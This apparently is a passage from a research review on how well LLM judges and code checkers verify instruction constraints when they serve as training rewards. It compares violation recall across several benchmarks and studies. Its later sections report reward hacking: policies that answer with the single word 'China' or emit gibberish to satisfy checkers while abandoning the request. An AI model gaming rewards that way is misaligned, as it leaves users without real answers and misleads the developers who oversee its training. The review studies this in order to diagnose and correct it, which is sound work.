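Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *SEQUOR*, which tests whether models keep following constraints over long conversations. To choose a judge, they paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, they asked both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. They labeled each answer according to what the model had been asked to write, and checked a subset by hand.

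| Judge | Compliant answers passed | Violating answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

All four judges caught at least 98% of the violations and wrongly rejected 9% to 15% of the compliant answers. A developer with only this evidence would worry that judges are too strict.

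Some of the wrong rejections may be errors in the labels, however. A response meant to satisfy a constraint can fail to do so, and if the judge correctly rejects it, the test counts this as a wrong rejection. These label errors make a judge look too strict, but they do not affect its recall on deliberate violations. Label errors in the other direction should be rare, because a response meant to violate a constraint will rarely comply by accident.

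### Whether the source of the violations explains the difference

Several differences besides the source could explain why judges did so well on SEQUOR's violations. One is that Canaverde and colleagues asked about one constraint at a time. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, pointwise judging raised Qwen-3-32B's recall on soft constraints from 20.9% to 54.7%, which still left 45% of violations undetected.

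SEQUOR's constraints are also more objective than most soft constraints, but Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 69.2% of natural violations when Zeng and colleagues gave it hard constraints one at a time. Pointwise judging and objective constraints together therefore do not seem to be enough for 98% recall.

Two of SEQUOR's judges were also tested in RubricEval, which uses natural responses, and both were much less accurate on its hard set. SEQUOR has equal numbers of compliant and violating answers, so its overall accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. GPT-oss-120B scored 93.6% on SEQUOR, 89.6% on RubricEval's easy set and 75.9% on its hard set. Qwen3-235B scored 91.5% on SEQUOR in its instruct version, and 89.9% and 63.9% on RubricEval's easy and hard sets. The drop is partly due to RubricEval's design, because Pan and colleagues deliberately selected disputed cases, but it shows that high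 scores on SEQUOR do not carry over to difficult natural cases.

The way Canaverde and colleagues filtered their constraints is a more serious alternative explanation. To exclude constraints that models satisfy without being asked, such as writing in proper English, they collected responses to tasks that did not mention a given constraint, and kept the constraint only if each of three judges failed at least 70% of those responses. This filter also removes constraints that a judge tends to pass regardless of the response.

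Those three judges were GPT-oss-120B, GLM-4.7 and the instruct version of Qwen3-235B. The later test covered the same three plus the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, so it probably left out many of the constraints on which these judges would have been most lenient.

Other studies suggest that the source of the violations also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. SEQUOR shows the same pattern with a different kind of judge and task.

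They also cite a study of verifiers that check answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. Wen and colleagues similarly found that judges were worse at ranking responses from stronger models. Both results concern natural responses and suggest that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect.

The difference may depend on how obvious the violation is, rather than on whether the writer intended it. In MCJudgeBench, where all the responses are natural, judges identified clear violations better than partial ones, and most deliberate violations are probably clear. But obviousness cannot explain everything. In Kruthof's study, people considered 27 requirements outright violated, and the judge marked none of them as violated. Those violations appeared in long proposals, where they may have been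 easier to overlook than in a short answer with one constraint.

The difference is most likely due mainly to whether the violations were natural or deliberate, and SEQUOR's filtering probably adds to it. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same judge both kinds of violations of the same unfiltered constraints, labelled by the same people.

For a training reward, the results on natural responses are the better guide, because a policy's violations are usually failed attempts to comply.

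### How general the lean towards passing is

Gupta and Joshi concluded from their survey that LLM checkers mostly err by accepting responses they should reject. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one LLM verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. They extend the conclusion to judges that apply rubrics, citing a weak judge with 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science prompts.

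The evidence on rubrics is thinner than on answer checking. The science figures come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and are shares of all judgements, not false-positive rates. Gupta and Joshi also cite the balanced accuracies from RubricEval, but these do not show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict. The results from Zeng and colleagues and Wen and colleagues support the conclusion more directly, as do the lenient judges of programming feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues.

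In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends on what it tests and who built it, rather than leniency being a fixed property of language models. When language models wrote tests for repaired code, for example, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. GPT-5.2's errors on MCJudgeBench show that a judge of instruction following can also be too strict.

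Leniency is best documented for open models that judge natural responses. Three of the four judges that Zeng and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family, but IF-RewardBench found similar weaknesses in Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The evidence is mixed for judges released in 2026. Kruthof found severe leniency on long proposals. In MCJudgeBench, however, most configurations, including both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, made enough errors that some must have been wrong rejections or "partial" labels on constraints that the response fully met.

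## Why judges pass responses that break a constraint

Judges catch fewer violations when they check several constraints in one call or have to find one passage in a long document. They also rank responses less well when they answer without reasoning first. Researchers have tested these effects by running the same judge on the same responses in two ways. Judges also seem to accept partial compliance, and they do worse on subjective constraints and on responses from stronger models, but the evidence for these explanations is weaker because it mostly compares cases that differ in several respects at once.

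### Several constraints in one call

Suppose the travel mug prompt also asks for a description that addresses commuters, avoids clichés and never mentions rival products. A response meets every constraint except the last, because it promises coffee "hotter than any other mug can manage". A judge that checks only for rival products has one thing to look for, but a judge that checks all four soft constraints in a batch has to give four verdicts on a text that reads well and meets the other three, and it may pass the comparison too.

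Zeng and colleagues ran four judges both ways on the same labelled responses. Violation recall rose with pointwise judging in all eight comparisons.

| Judge | Soft, batch | Soft, pointwise | Hard, batch | Hard, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 74.5% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.1% | 57.5% | 44.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.9% | 54.7% | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 12.3% | 39.3% | 9.2% | 29.6% |

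On soft constraints, pointwise judging cut Qwen-3-32B's missed violations by 43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 30%.

The judges did not raise their recall simply by failing more responses. Qwen-3-32B's "precision" on soft constraints also rose, from 74.5% to 83.5%. If about 30% of the cases were violations, as the figures imply, Qwen-3-32B passed 96% to 98% of the compliant cases with pointwise judging, one or two points fewer than in batches. This holds on either reading of "precision".

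Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to some form of bias that arises when a model assesses several constraints together, but they don't specify which form. The judge might base every verdict on a general impression of the response, or it might reason less about each constraint. If early verdicts influence later ones, shuffling the constraints should change the verdicts, which would be easy to test.

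The number of constraints in the instruction also matters. When it went from one soft constraint to two, the judge's recall fell by 5.6 points and its "precision" by 2.5, and performance kept falling as the number of constraints grew. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of batch with pointwise judging, because instructions with more constraints may also be harder to judge for other reasons. The drop is also much smaller than the 34-point gap between Qwen-3-32B's two results on soft constraints, so if extra constraints explain that gap, most of the loss must come after the second one.

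The evidence that batch judging does harm is mixed. Wen and colleagues used it throughout IF-RewardBench, citing earlier work in which it was cheaper and gave better results with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. But the recall of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose by 24 points on soft constraints when it judged them one at a time.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that grading each criterion separately, rather than in a batch, changed judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. The batches were probably long, since 100 prompts produced about 3,200 labels. But most of those judges were stronger than the Qwen models, and the strongest judge in Zeng and colleagues' data also gained least from pointwise judging. A small change in agreement can also hide a larger change in recall if the judge wrongly rejects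 more compliant responses as well. Batch judging seems to hurt weaker judges most, and those are the ones developers can afford to run throughout training.

### Too little reasoning

Wen and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of two judges, so that they answered without a long chain of thought. GLM-4.6's ranking score (Kendall's tau-b) fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen-3-32B's fell from 0.285 to 0.253. Reasoning helped both judges, so a judge in a batch plausibly does worse because it reasons less about each constraint. The test measured ranking, though, so it does not show how many of the extra errors were missed violations.

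They also asked whether the errors were random. If a judge misses a violation on one run but would catch it on most others, a majority vote over several runs should correct the mistake. Voting over seven runs raised GLM-4.6's score to 0.484 but Qwen-3-32B's only to 0.298, so most of Qwen-3-32B's errors must recur from run to run. Recurring errors are worse for training than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them.

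### One passage in a long document

A constraint can apply to one part of a response. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such cases, in which a model drafts a document from an outline and each section has its own constraints. One task asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships whose history section traces the event back to its first official tournament. A response might put that account under "Notable Moments and Records" and fill the history section with remarks about the sport's popularity. This breaks the constraint, but a judge that reads the whole document may pass the response because it finds the first tournament in another section.

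Goldstein and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, 227 labeled as compliant and 78 as violations. In one condition, the judge received the original request with all its constraints, the complete response and the single criterion to check. In the other, it received a short substitute request for one section and only the text that the criterion applied to. The table also gives Youden's J.

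| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught, of 78 | Wrong rejections, of 227 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 (5%) | 22 (10%) | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 49 (63%) | 96 (42%) | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 (13%) | 3 (1%) | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant part | 33 (42%) | 6 (3%) | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant part | 28 (36%) | 39 (17%) | 0.19 |
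| Qwen3-32B | Relevant part | 48 (62%) | 72 (32%) | 0.30 |

When given the whole document, both judges passed nearly all of the 305 pairs. Qwen2.5-32B passed 279 and Gemma-4-31B passed 292. Qwen2.5-32B passed a slightly larger share of the violations than of the compliant cases, so its verdicts were no better than guesses. Batch judging cannot be the cause, because each judge had only one criterion to check in both conditions. Pointwise judging is evidently not enough when the response is long.

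Gemma-4-31B improved most clearly when given only the relevant part of the document instead of the whole. It caught 23 more violations and wrongly rejected only three more compliant cases. The 95% Wilson interval for its recall was 7% to 22% with the whole document and 32% to 53% with the relevant part, so the intervals do not overlap. Qwen2.5-32B caught 45 more violations but wrongly rejected 74 more compliant cases, so much of its higher recall comes from rejecting more cases of both kinds.

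Qwen2.5-32B's results with the relevant part also need some caution, because Goldstein and colleagues balanced the sample partly by that judge's own verdicts in that condition. The judge rejected almost half the pairs. If it rejects a smaller share of ordinary responses, this sample overstates both its recall and its rate of wrong rejections.

Goldstein and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B missed 68 violations when it had the whole document and 45 when it had only the relevant passage. Failure to find the passage can therefore account for about a third of its misses. This only partly supports their conclusion that a judge with a long document mostly fails to locate the relevant passage rather than to judge it.

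The comparison also shortened the request along with the text, leaving out the other constraints, so the long list of instructions may have distracted the judge as much as the long response did. In a further test, Goldstein and colleagues gave the judge the whole section instead of only the relevant table or list, and macro-F1 changed by at most one point. A little surrounding text therefore seems harmless, but nobody has yet lengthened the response step by step while keeping the request fixed.

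Some of the remaining 45 misses may come from the scoring scale. The judge rated each passage from 1 to 5, and a 4 counted as a pass. Goldstein and colleagues set this cut-off by hand and did not calibrate it against the human labels. A passage that mostly meets a criterion could easily earn a 4.

### Partial compliance counted as compliance

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the largest collection of wrongly credited criteria. It contains 53,447 criteria, gathered while training policies on medical and scientific questions, that the training judge passed and three stronger models all rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the three objections, then wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these sentences into types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to a type.

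One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented examples below show how a response could fail to meet it and still pass. The second row uses a different criterion, which asks for at least three symptoms.

| Type of error | Subtype | Share | Response that a judge might wrongly pass |
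|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion (36.0%) | One part missing | 32.9% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions dilution |
| | Too few items | 3.1% | Lists two symptoms |
| Implied content treated as stated (34.6%) | Claim inferred | 17.9% | Says that haemoglobin readings fall although the body makes more red cells |
| | Explanation missing | 16.6% | Says that pregnancy dilutes the blood but not why |
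| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Says that total blood volume, not plasma volume, increases more than red cell mass |
| | Topic only | 21.1% | Discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy in general terms |

The shares for too few items and for related concepts are calculated by subtraction. The types also overlap. For example, a response that says pregnancy dilutes the blood without saying why lacks an explanation, and it also meets only one part of a compound criterion. Missing explanations and partly met compound criteria together make up about half of all the cases, so the most common error is to accept a response that contains the main point but lacks something else the criterion requires.

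The judges reached different verdicts because of how they applied the grading prompt, not because its instructions were vague. The prompt told every judge to return true only if the response met all parts of a criterion. It made one exception, for criteria that introduce examples with words such as "including", where a response need not cover every example. A judge could stretch that exception to items the criterion does require, but the three stronger models worked from the same prompt and rejected these cases.

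Both training judges made nearly the same mix of errors, although the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B. The paper takes this as a sign that the errors come from basic limits of rubric grading rather than one model's weaknesses. But both judges graded the same kind of rubrics, so the mix may instead reflect how many criteria have several parts or require a precise claim. The same two models also described and sorted every case, and their tendencies could make the two judges look more alike than they are.

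No person labelled these passes, so how many were wrong is also uncertain. On a separate set labelled by experts, the unanimous verdict of the three-model panel had a macro-F1 of about 80% in both domains. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored slightly lower, with 76% in medicine and 75% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80%, level with the panel. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel was right when it disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B.

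Human labels support the general pattern, since most judges in MCJudgeBench were also lenient on partly met constraints. Neither study changed the criteria to see whether the verdicts changed. Splitting the plasma criterion into two, one about volume and one about dilution, would show whether judges overlook the second part or consider it unimportant.

### Subjective and conditional constraints

Suppose a user asks the model to write as Winston Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The response opens with "As Prime Minister, I have seen this war through" but continues in the neutral prose of an encyclopedia. The opening adopts the role and the request doesn't forbid any particular phrase, so whether the response complies depends on how much of Churchill's voice a reader expects.

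Wen and colleagues sorted IF-RewardBench's constraints into seven categories and compared judges by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts follow the labels. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and a judge gains nothing by passing everything. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style, such as a request for magical realism, and situation, which includes playing a role such as Churchill. The coefficient combines both kinds of error, so it does not show whether judges were too lenient or too strict on these constraints.

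Zeng and colleagues' annotators agreed less on soft constraints, which suggests that labels for subjective constraints are less certain. Uncertain labels cannot fully explain the judges' lower accuracy on style and situation constraints, because the people who repeated the labelling for IF-RewardBench lost less accuracy on them than the judges did. Wen and colleagues suggest that a finer scale may suit such constraints better than a pass-or-fail verdict.

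Subjectivity does not explain most missed violations, however. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, judges also missed many violations of hard constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall in batches was only two points higher on hard constraints than on soft ones, and with pointwise judging it did better on soft ones. Qwen-2.5-32B caught fewer violations of hard constraints than of soft ones under both methods. The comparison is rough because the hard and soft constraints came from different benchmarks, but it gives no sign that judges would catch most violations if the constraints were objective.

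Judges also did worse when a constraint depended on a condition or a sequence of steps than when several constraints applied together. One of Wen and colleagues' examples asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, which contains no animal, so a fluent description in English is a violation. A judge that skips the condition would pass it because English is one of the two permitted languages.

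### Conflicting instructions

Some judges reward a violation because they apply the wrong instruction. Many applications give the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that take priority over the user's. In one case from IF-RewardBench, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. Given one response that followed the system prompt and one that followed the user, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the one that followed the user. The explanation GLM-4.6 generated was that the latest and most specific request should take priority.

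On instructions drawn from a benchmark of such conflicts, 14 of 16 judges ranked responses worse than chance, with a tau-b of −0.57 for GLM-4.6 and −0.45 for Qwen-3-32B. Only Gemini 3 Flash (0.16) and GPT-5-mini (0.21) scored above zero.

In these tests, the judge compared two responses as a whole and had to work out which constraints applied. When Wen and colleagues gave judges a checklist of the applicable constraints, strong judges did about as well with system prompts as without them. Training that supplies such a checklist should avoid most of these errors, if whoever writes the checklist resolves the conflict correctly.

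### Stronger writers and longer instructions

Wen and colleagues divided the models that wrote the responses into four groups, from small open models to commercial ones, and found that judges rank the stronger models' responses less well. One plausible reason is that a strong model's remaining violations are subtle. If told never to mention rival products, a weak model might name one, while a strong model might write "time to retire the leaky one", which only hints at a competitor.

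The ranking scores cannot confirm this. All the responses to a given instruction came from the same model, and Wen and colleagues point out that a stronger model's responses differ less from one another. Similar responses are harder to rank, even for a judge that catches the same share of violations. The groups also answered different instructions, so their difficulty may have varied along with the strength of the model that wrote the responses.

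Judges ranked responses less well when instructions had more constraints and when conversations had four or more turns. The same caution applies to the first result, because more constraints can worsen the ranking even if the judge is just as accurate on each one. A response's score is the average of all its verdicts, so each extra constraint gives the judge another chance to make an error that changes the ranking. Suppose two mug descriptions differ only in tone, and the judge correctly fails the dry one. If it then wrongly fails the playful one for a cliché that is not there, the two tie. This will happen more often as the list of constraints grows.

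## How rule-based checkers compare with LLM judges

Zeng and colleagues tested code and LLM judges against human labels on hard constraints. Code did better, but it still missed about a fifth of the violations that people found. Even with accurate checkers, a policy rewarded only by code can learn to give useless answers that meet every constraint, because the checkers don't measure how well an answer does the task.

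### Both on the same responses

A fair comparison tests the checker and the judge on the same responses and the same hard constraints, and uses human labels as the correct verdicts. If the labels came from the checker, it would score 100% by definition, and the judge would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed. If they came from another language model, that model might miscount words the same way the judge does.

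The test that Zeng and colleagues ran on 100 IFEval instances meets these conditions. The judges in the table checked constraints in batches.

| Method | "Precision" | Violation recall | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 96.0% | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 76.5% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 71.5% | 9.2% | 90.8% |

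Pointwise judging narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rate limits also made that model impractical as a training reward, so the realistic alternative to rule-based checkers was an open model.

The checker caught more violations than any of the four judges and wrongly rejected fewer responses, so it is not simply stricter. This holds for either meaning of "precision". If "precision" means agreement with the human labels, the checker made 4 errors per 100 responses. Those errors include the 18.8% of violations it missed, so at most 21 responses in 100 can have been violations. Qwen-3-32B made 23.5 errors per 100, and at most 15 of those can be missed violations, so it wrongly rejected at least 8 compliant responses. If "precision" means the share of rejections that were correct, 23.5% of Qwen-3-32B's rejections were wrong, against 4% of the checker's.

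The sample is small, though. The model that wrote the responses meets every constraint in 72.5% of IFEval prompts, so about 28 of 100 responses would contain a violation. With 28, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 63% to 92% for the checker, 47% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% to 49% for Qwen-3-32B. The checker is clearly better than Qwen-3-32B, but its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. The intervals would be somewhat narrower if the figures average several responses or runs.

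Zeng and colleagues call rule-based checkers a "near-perfect ground truth". That description fits the 96% figure better than the 81% figure. They do not say which violations the checker missed.

### How code goes wrong

Suppose the travel mug prompt also asks for a list of exactly three features. A developer might write this checker:

```python
items = [line for line in response.splitlines() if line.startswith("- ")]
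passed = len(items) == 3
```

The code splits the response into lines, keeps those that start with a hyphen and a space, and passes the response if exactly three remain.

| List in the response | Meets the constraint? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphens before "Leakproof lid", "Fits cup holders" and "Keeps drinks hot" | Yes | Pass |
| Hyphens before "Leakproof", "Does not leak" and "Never leaks" | No, it gives one feature three times | Pass (missed violation) |
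| The same features as in the first row, numbered 1 to 3 | Yes | Fail (wrong rejection) |

The developer could fix the wrong rejection by also counting lines that start with a digit. But the checker would then count two numbered features followed by the slogan "100% happy commuters!" as three features. Zhou and colleagues' looser score for IFEval can also pass responses that violate the instruction.

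Readers may disagree about whether the second response breaks the constraint, depending on how literally they take the wording. A person who wants three features would fail the response, but a person who only wants three list items might not. Such differences could explain some of the violations that Zeng and colleagues' experts found and the checker missed.

Other errors are ordinary bugs, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several in IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the character-counting function accepted only the letters a to z. Another tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas, so no response can comply. In some cases the prompt's wording contradicts the checker's settings. Only a small number of test cases had such flaws, and the researchers corrected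 them.

Errors are much more common when the code first has to work out how a response is organised. *Logical AI OS* (2026) includes an audit of a checker for instruction following. The checker had marked 94 requests about structure, such as the number of items or a word in the title, as violated. Only 30 of these verdicts were right. Another 49 were measurement errors, where the code had failed, for example, to recognise numbered lists as lists or the first line of a response as its title. In the remaining 15, the checker had tested for something other than what the prompt meant.

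The same audit found no measurement errors in a sample of 60 passes, so this checker's errors were mostly wrongful rejections. The sample is too small to rule out occasional missed violations, since the Wilson interval for the error rate extends to 6%. The auditors were two AI models rather than people. They agreed on whether the checker was right in 87% of the cases they reviewed, and the counts above come from one of them.

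Developers can look for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections before training by writing test responses whose correct verdict they know. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a checker for the format of the note that an agent hands over at the end of its work. In a test on 133 inputs, the checker accepted all 30 valid notes, including one at the limit of 180 words, and rejected all 93 invalid ones, including one with 181 words. It returned "unresolved" for the other ten, which lacked the necessary evidence. Tests like these only cover the errors that someone thought of, and this checker does not examine whether the note is true.

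### Mathematics as a contrast

When rule checkers in mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, which is the opposite of the error that Zeng and colleagues measured. They compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer, so a wrong answer rarely passes, but a correct one fails if the code does not recognise the way it is written.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule checkers on answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample (kappa of 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. For example, a checker might fail "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". The paper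 uses "recall" for the share of correct answers accepted, which is the pass rate on compliant cases, not violation recall.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. It counted a response as correct only if two language models both accepted it, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, so it is not directly comparable with the 14%.

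These rejections waste training data. Early in one run, the checker rejected every response to 50% of the prompts, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. Such prompts provide no training signal in GRPO, so the policy's correct answers to about 15% of all prompts went unused.

Model-based verifiers, which are language models that compare an answer with the reference, recover many of the correct answers that rule checkers reject. Huang and colleagues tested several verifiers on only the answers that a rule checker had not passed. The best one accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. The researchers then trained a policy using both methods, with a model rechecking whatever the rule checker rejected. This policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the rule checker alone.

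A verifier can accept more correct answers without providing a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to verify answers, which raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct. After about 450 training steps with this verifier in the combination, the policy was earning rewards for a single "{" or for long stretches of gibberish, and its real accuracy collapsed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* similarly notes that verifiers in its coding experiments could accept most correct programs and still give poor rewards.

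A discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, gave rewards that stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text in an answer can influence a verifier's written reasoning. Reasoning improved the judges' rankings in IF-RewardBench, so it may make a judge both more accurate on ordinary responses and easier to fool.

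A later paper, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), found that the error rates of mathematics checkers depend heavily on how developers configure them. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that preserved their meaning and gave them to four checkers, whose acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the checkers were the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases they both judged. Most of their wrong rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, which a few lines of code could remove. A policy would not produce these rewritings at the same rates, so the percentages do not predict how many correct answers a checker would reject during training.

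Xin also found that code-based checkers can accept wrong answers in mathematics. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01% to avoid rejecting answers over rounding. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it therefore accepted answers that were off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

Different kinds of rule-based checkers tend to make different errors, according to Gupta and Joshi's 2026 survey. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output on particular inputs, more often pass faulty programs. When researchers expanded the tests for one coding benchmark 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%.

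Instruction checkers are more like unit tests than answer checkers. They look for a property, such as three lines that start with a hyphen, and a response can have that property without being what the user wanted. Such false passes are much less likely when a checker compares an answer with a reference. We can therefore infer little about a checker for word counts or lists from evidence that a checker's passes in mathematics are nearly always right.

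### A correct verdict on half the task

A response to the mug prompt that consists only of the word "Leakproof" has fewer than 60 words and contains the keyword, so the rule checkers correctly pass it on both hard constraints. If training used only those checkers, this response would earn the full reward without describing the mug.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that models trained to meet checkable constraints met more of them but answered the underlying requests less well. The researchers trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts that each carried one to five constraints. The reward was the share of constraints that passed. On average, the score for meeting constraints on the benchmark IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated how well each response answered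 the underlying request on a scale from 1 to 10. This rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on average, and it fell in all five configurations. The LLM judge's ratings could be wrong in individual cases, but a lenient judge would be more likely to mask a decline than to show a false one.

Large commercial and open models show the same weakness. When given only a question, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checker passed this response because it contained five numbers, but the judges' average rating dropped to 2.00.

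The paper uses Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$:

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is high when the response meets the constraints, and rule checkers serve as a proxy for it. The second term is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone, and the reward does not measure it. The third term is the same for every response, so it does not affect which one is best.

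Rewarding the missing term directly did not work, because the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases. The researchers instead developed a method called CALIF, which gives a small bonus for a likelihood within a set range. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to the response when it sees only the request. Before training, that model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, normally form the lower and upper limits of the range. With $r$ as the share of constraints that pass, the reward is:

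$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response that meets the constraints but hardly addresses the request should fall below the range, and one that repeats itself endlessly should be above it, so neither should get the bonus.

With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.59, but the score for meeting constraints rose only to 34.64, a gain less than half as large as with checkers alone. Part of the gain from checkers alone came from abandoning the task. On prompts where a policy had learned to pass the checks, quality fell by 2.05 points after training on checkers alone and by 0.28 with CALIF.

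Goldstein and colleagues saw the collapse develop while training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public dataset whose reward is 1 if code finds that a response meets every constraint and close to 0 otherwise. The median response to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had already reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The policy responded with only the word "China" and earned a reward of 1.

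The standard benchmark scores barely reflected the collapse. By step 180, the model had gained 16 points on IFBench and 5 on IFEval, which both use rule checkers. It had lost only 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench, which also test content. The collapse may have been worst on prompts that resembled the training data.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained the same model on LIFT-Train, their own dataset of document-writing tasks. Its reward includes constraints on content, which an LLM judge checks. The median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. The model also improved slightly on the two benchmarks where training on IFTrain had made it worse. LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, so the prompts partly explain the longer responses. A version of LIFT-Train with IFEval-style prompts also avoided the collapse, which makes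 the prompt format a less likely explanation, but its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

LIFT-Train used Gemma-4-31B as its judge. When Goldstein and colleagues checked this model against human labels, it missed more than half of the violations. Even a judge this lenient can apparently stop a policy from answering in one word, because such an answer obviously breaks a content constraint.

The "China" response and the list that repeats one feature both earn rewards they should not. The code wrongly passes the list on a constraint that a person would fail. A person shown only the constraint on repeated words would agree with the code about "China", but the reward omits the request for a chapter. A developer can tell these problems apart by asking people to label first whether a response meets the constraint, considered alone, and then whether it does what the user asked.

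A better checker fixes the list example but not the "China" example, where the problem is a missing constraint. Violation recall and Youden's J don't detect such omissions either, because both measure how well verdicts match the constraints chosen for checking. A policy trained with a checker that scores perfectly on both could therefore still learn to answer in one word.

Training on checkers alone does not always end in collapse. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same 7B model on hard constraints only, its score on CFBench, which also covers soft constraints, rose from 44% to 49%. Their hard constraints were keywords and lengths, with the lengths taken from real responses. A one-word answer would fail most of these length requirements, so they may have incidentally kept the model doing the task. Running IFTrain with and without such length requirements would test this.

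### Whether hard constraints can predict recall on soft ones

Code can label responses to hard constraints at almost no cost, but people have to label responses to soft ones. If a judge's recall on hard constraints predicted its recall on soft ones, a developer could have the policy answer thousands of prompts with hard constraints, label the responses with a checker, and choose the judge that catches the most violations.

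Zeng and colleagues did not test this idea, but they measured recall on hard and soft constraints for four judges, each with batch and pointwise judging. Across the eight combinations of judge and format, the two recalls have a correlation of 0.94 and differ by 6 points on average and 11 at most. Within each format, the four judges rank in the same order on hard constraints as on soft ones.

This is only weak evidence for using hard constraints to compare judges. The eight pairs come from four models, three of them from the Qwen family, and the models vary widely in overall ability. A correlation across such different models does not show that hard constraints can separate two judges of similar strength. An 11-point error would also matter to a developer who needs to know how many violations a particular judge will miss.

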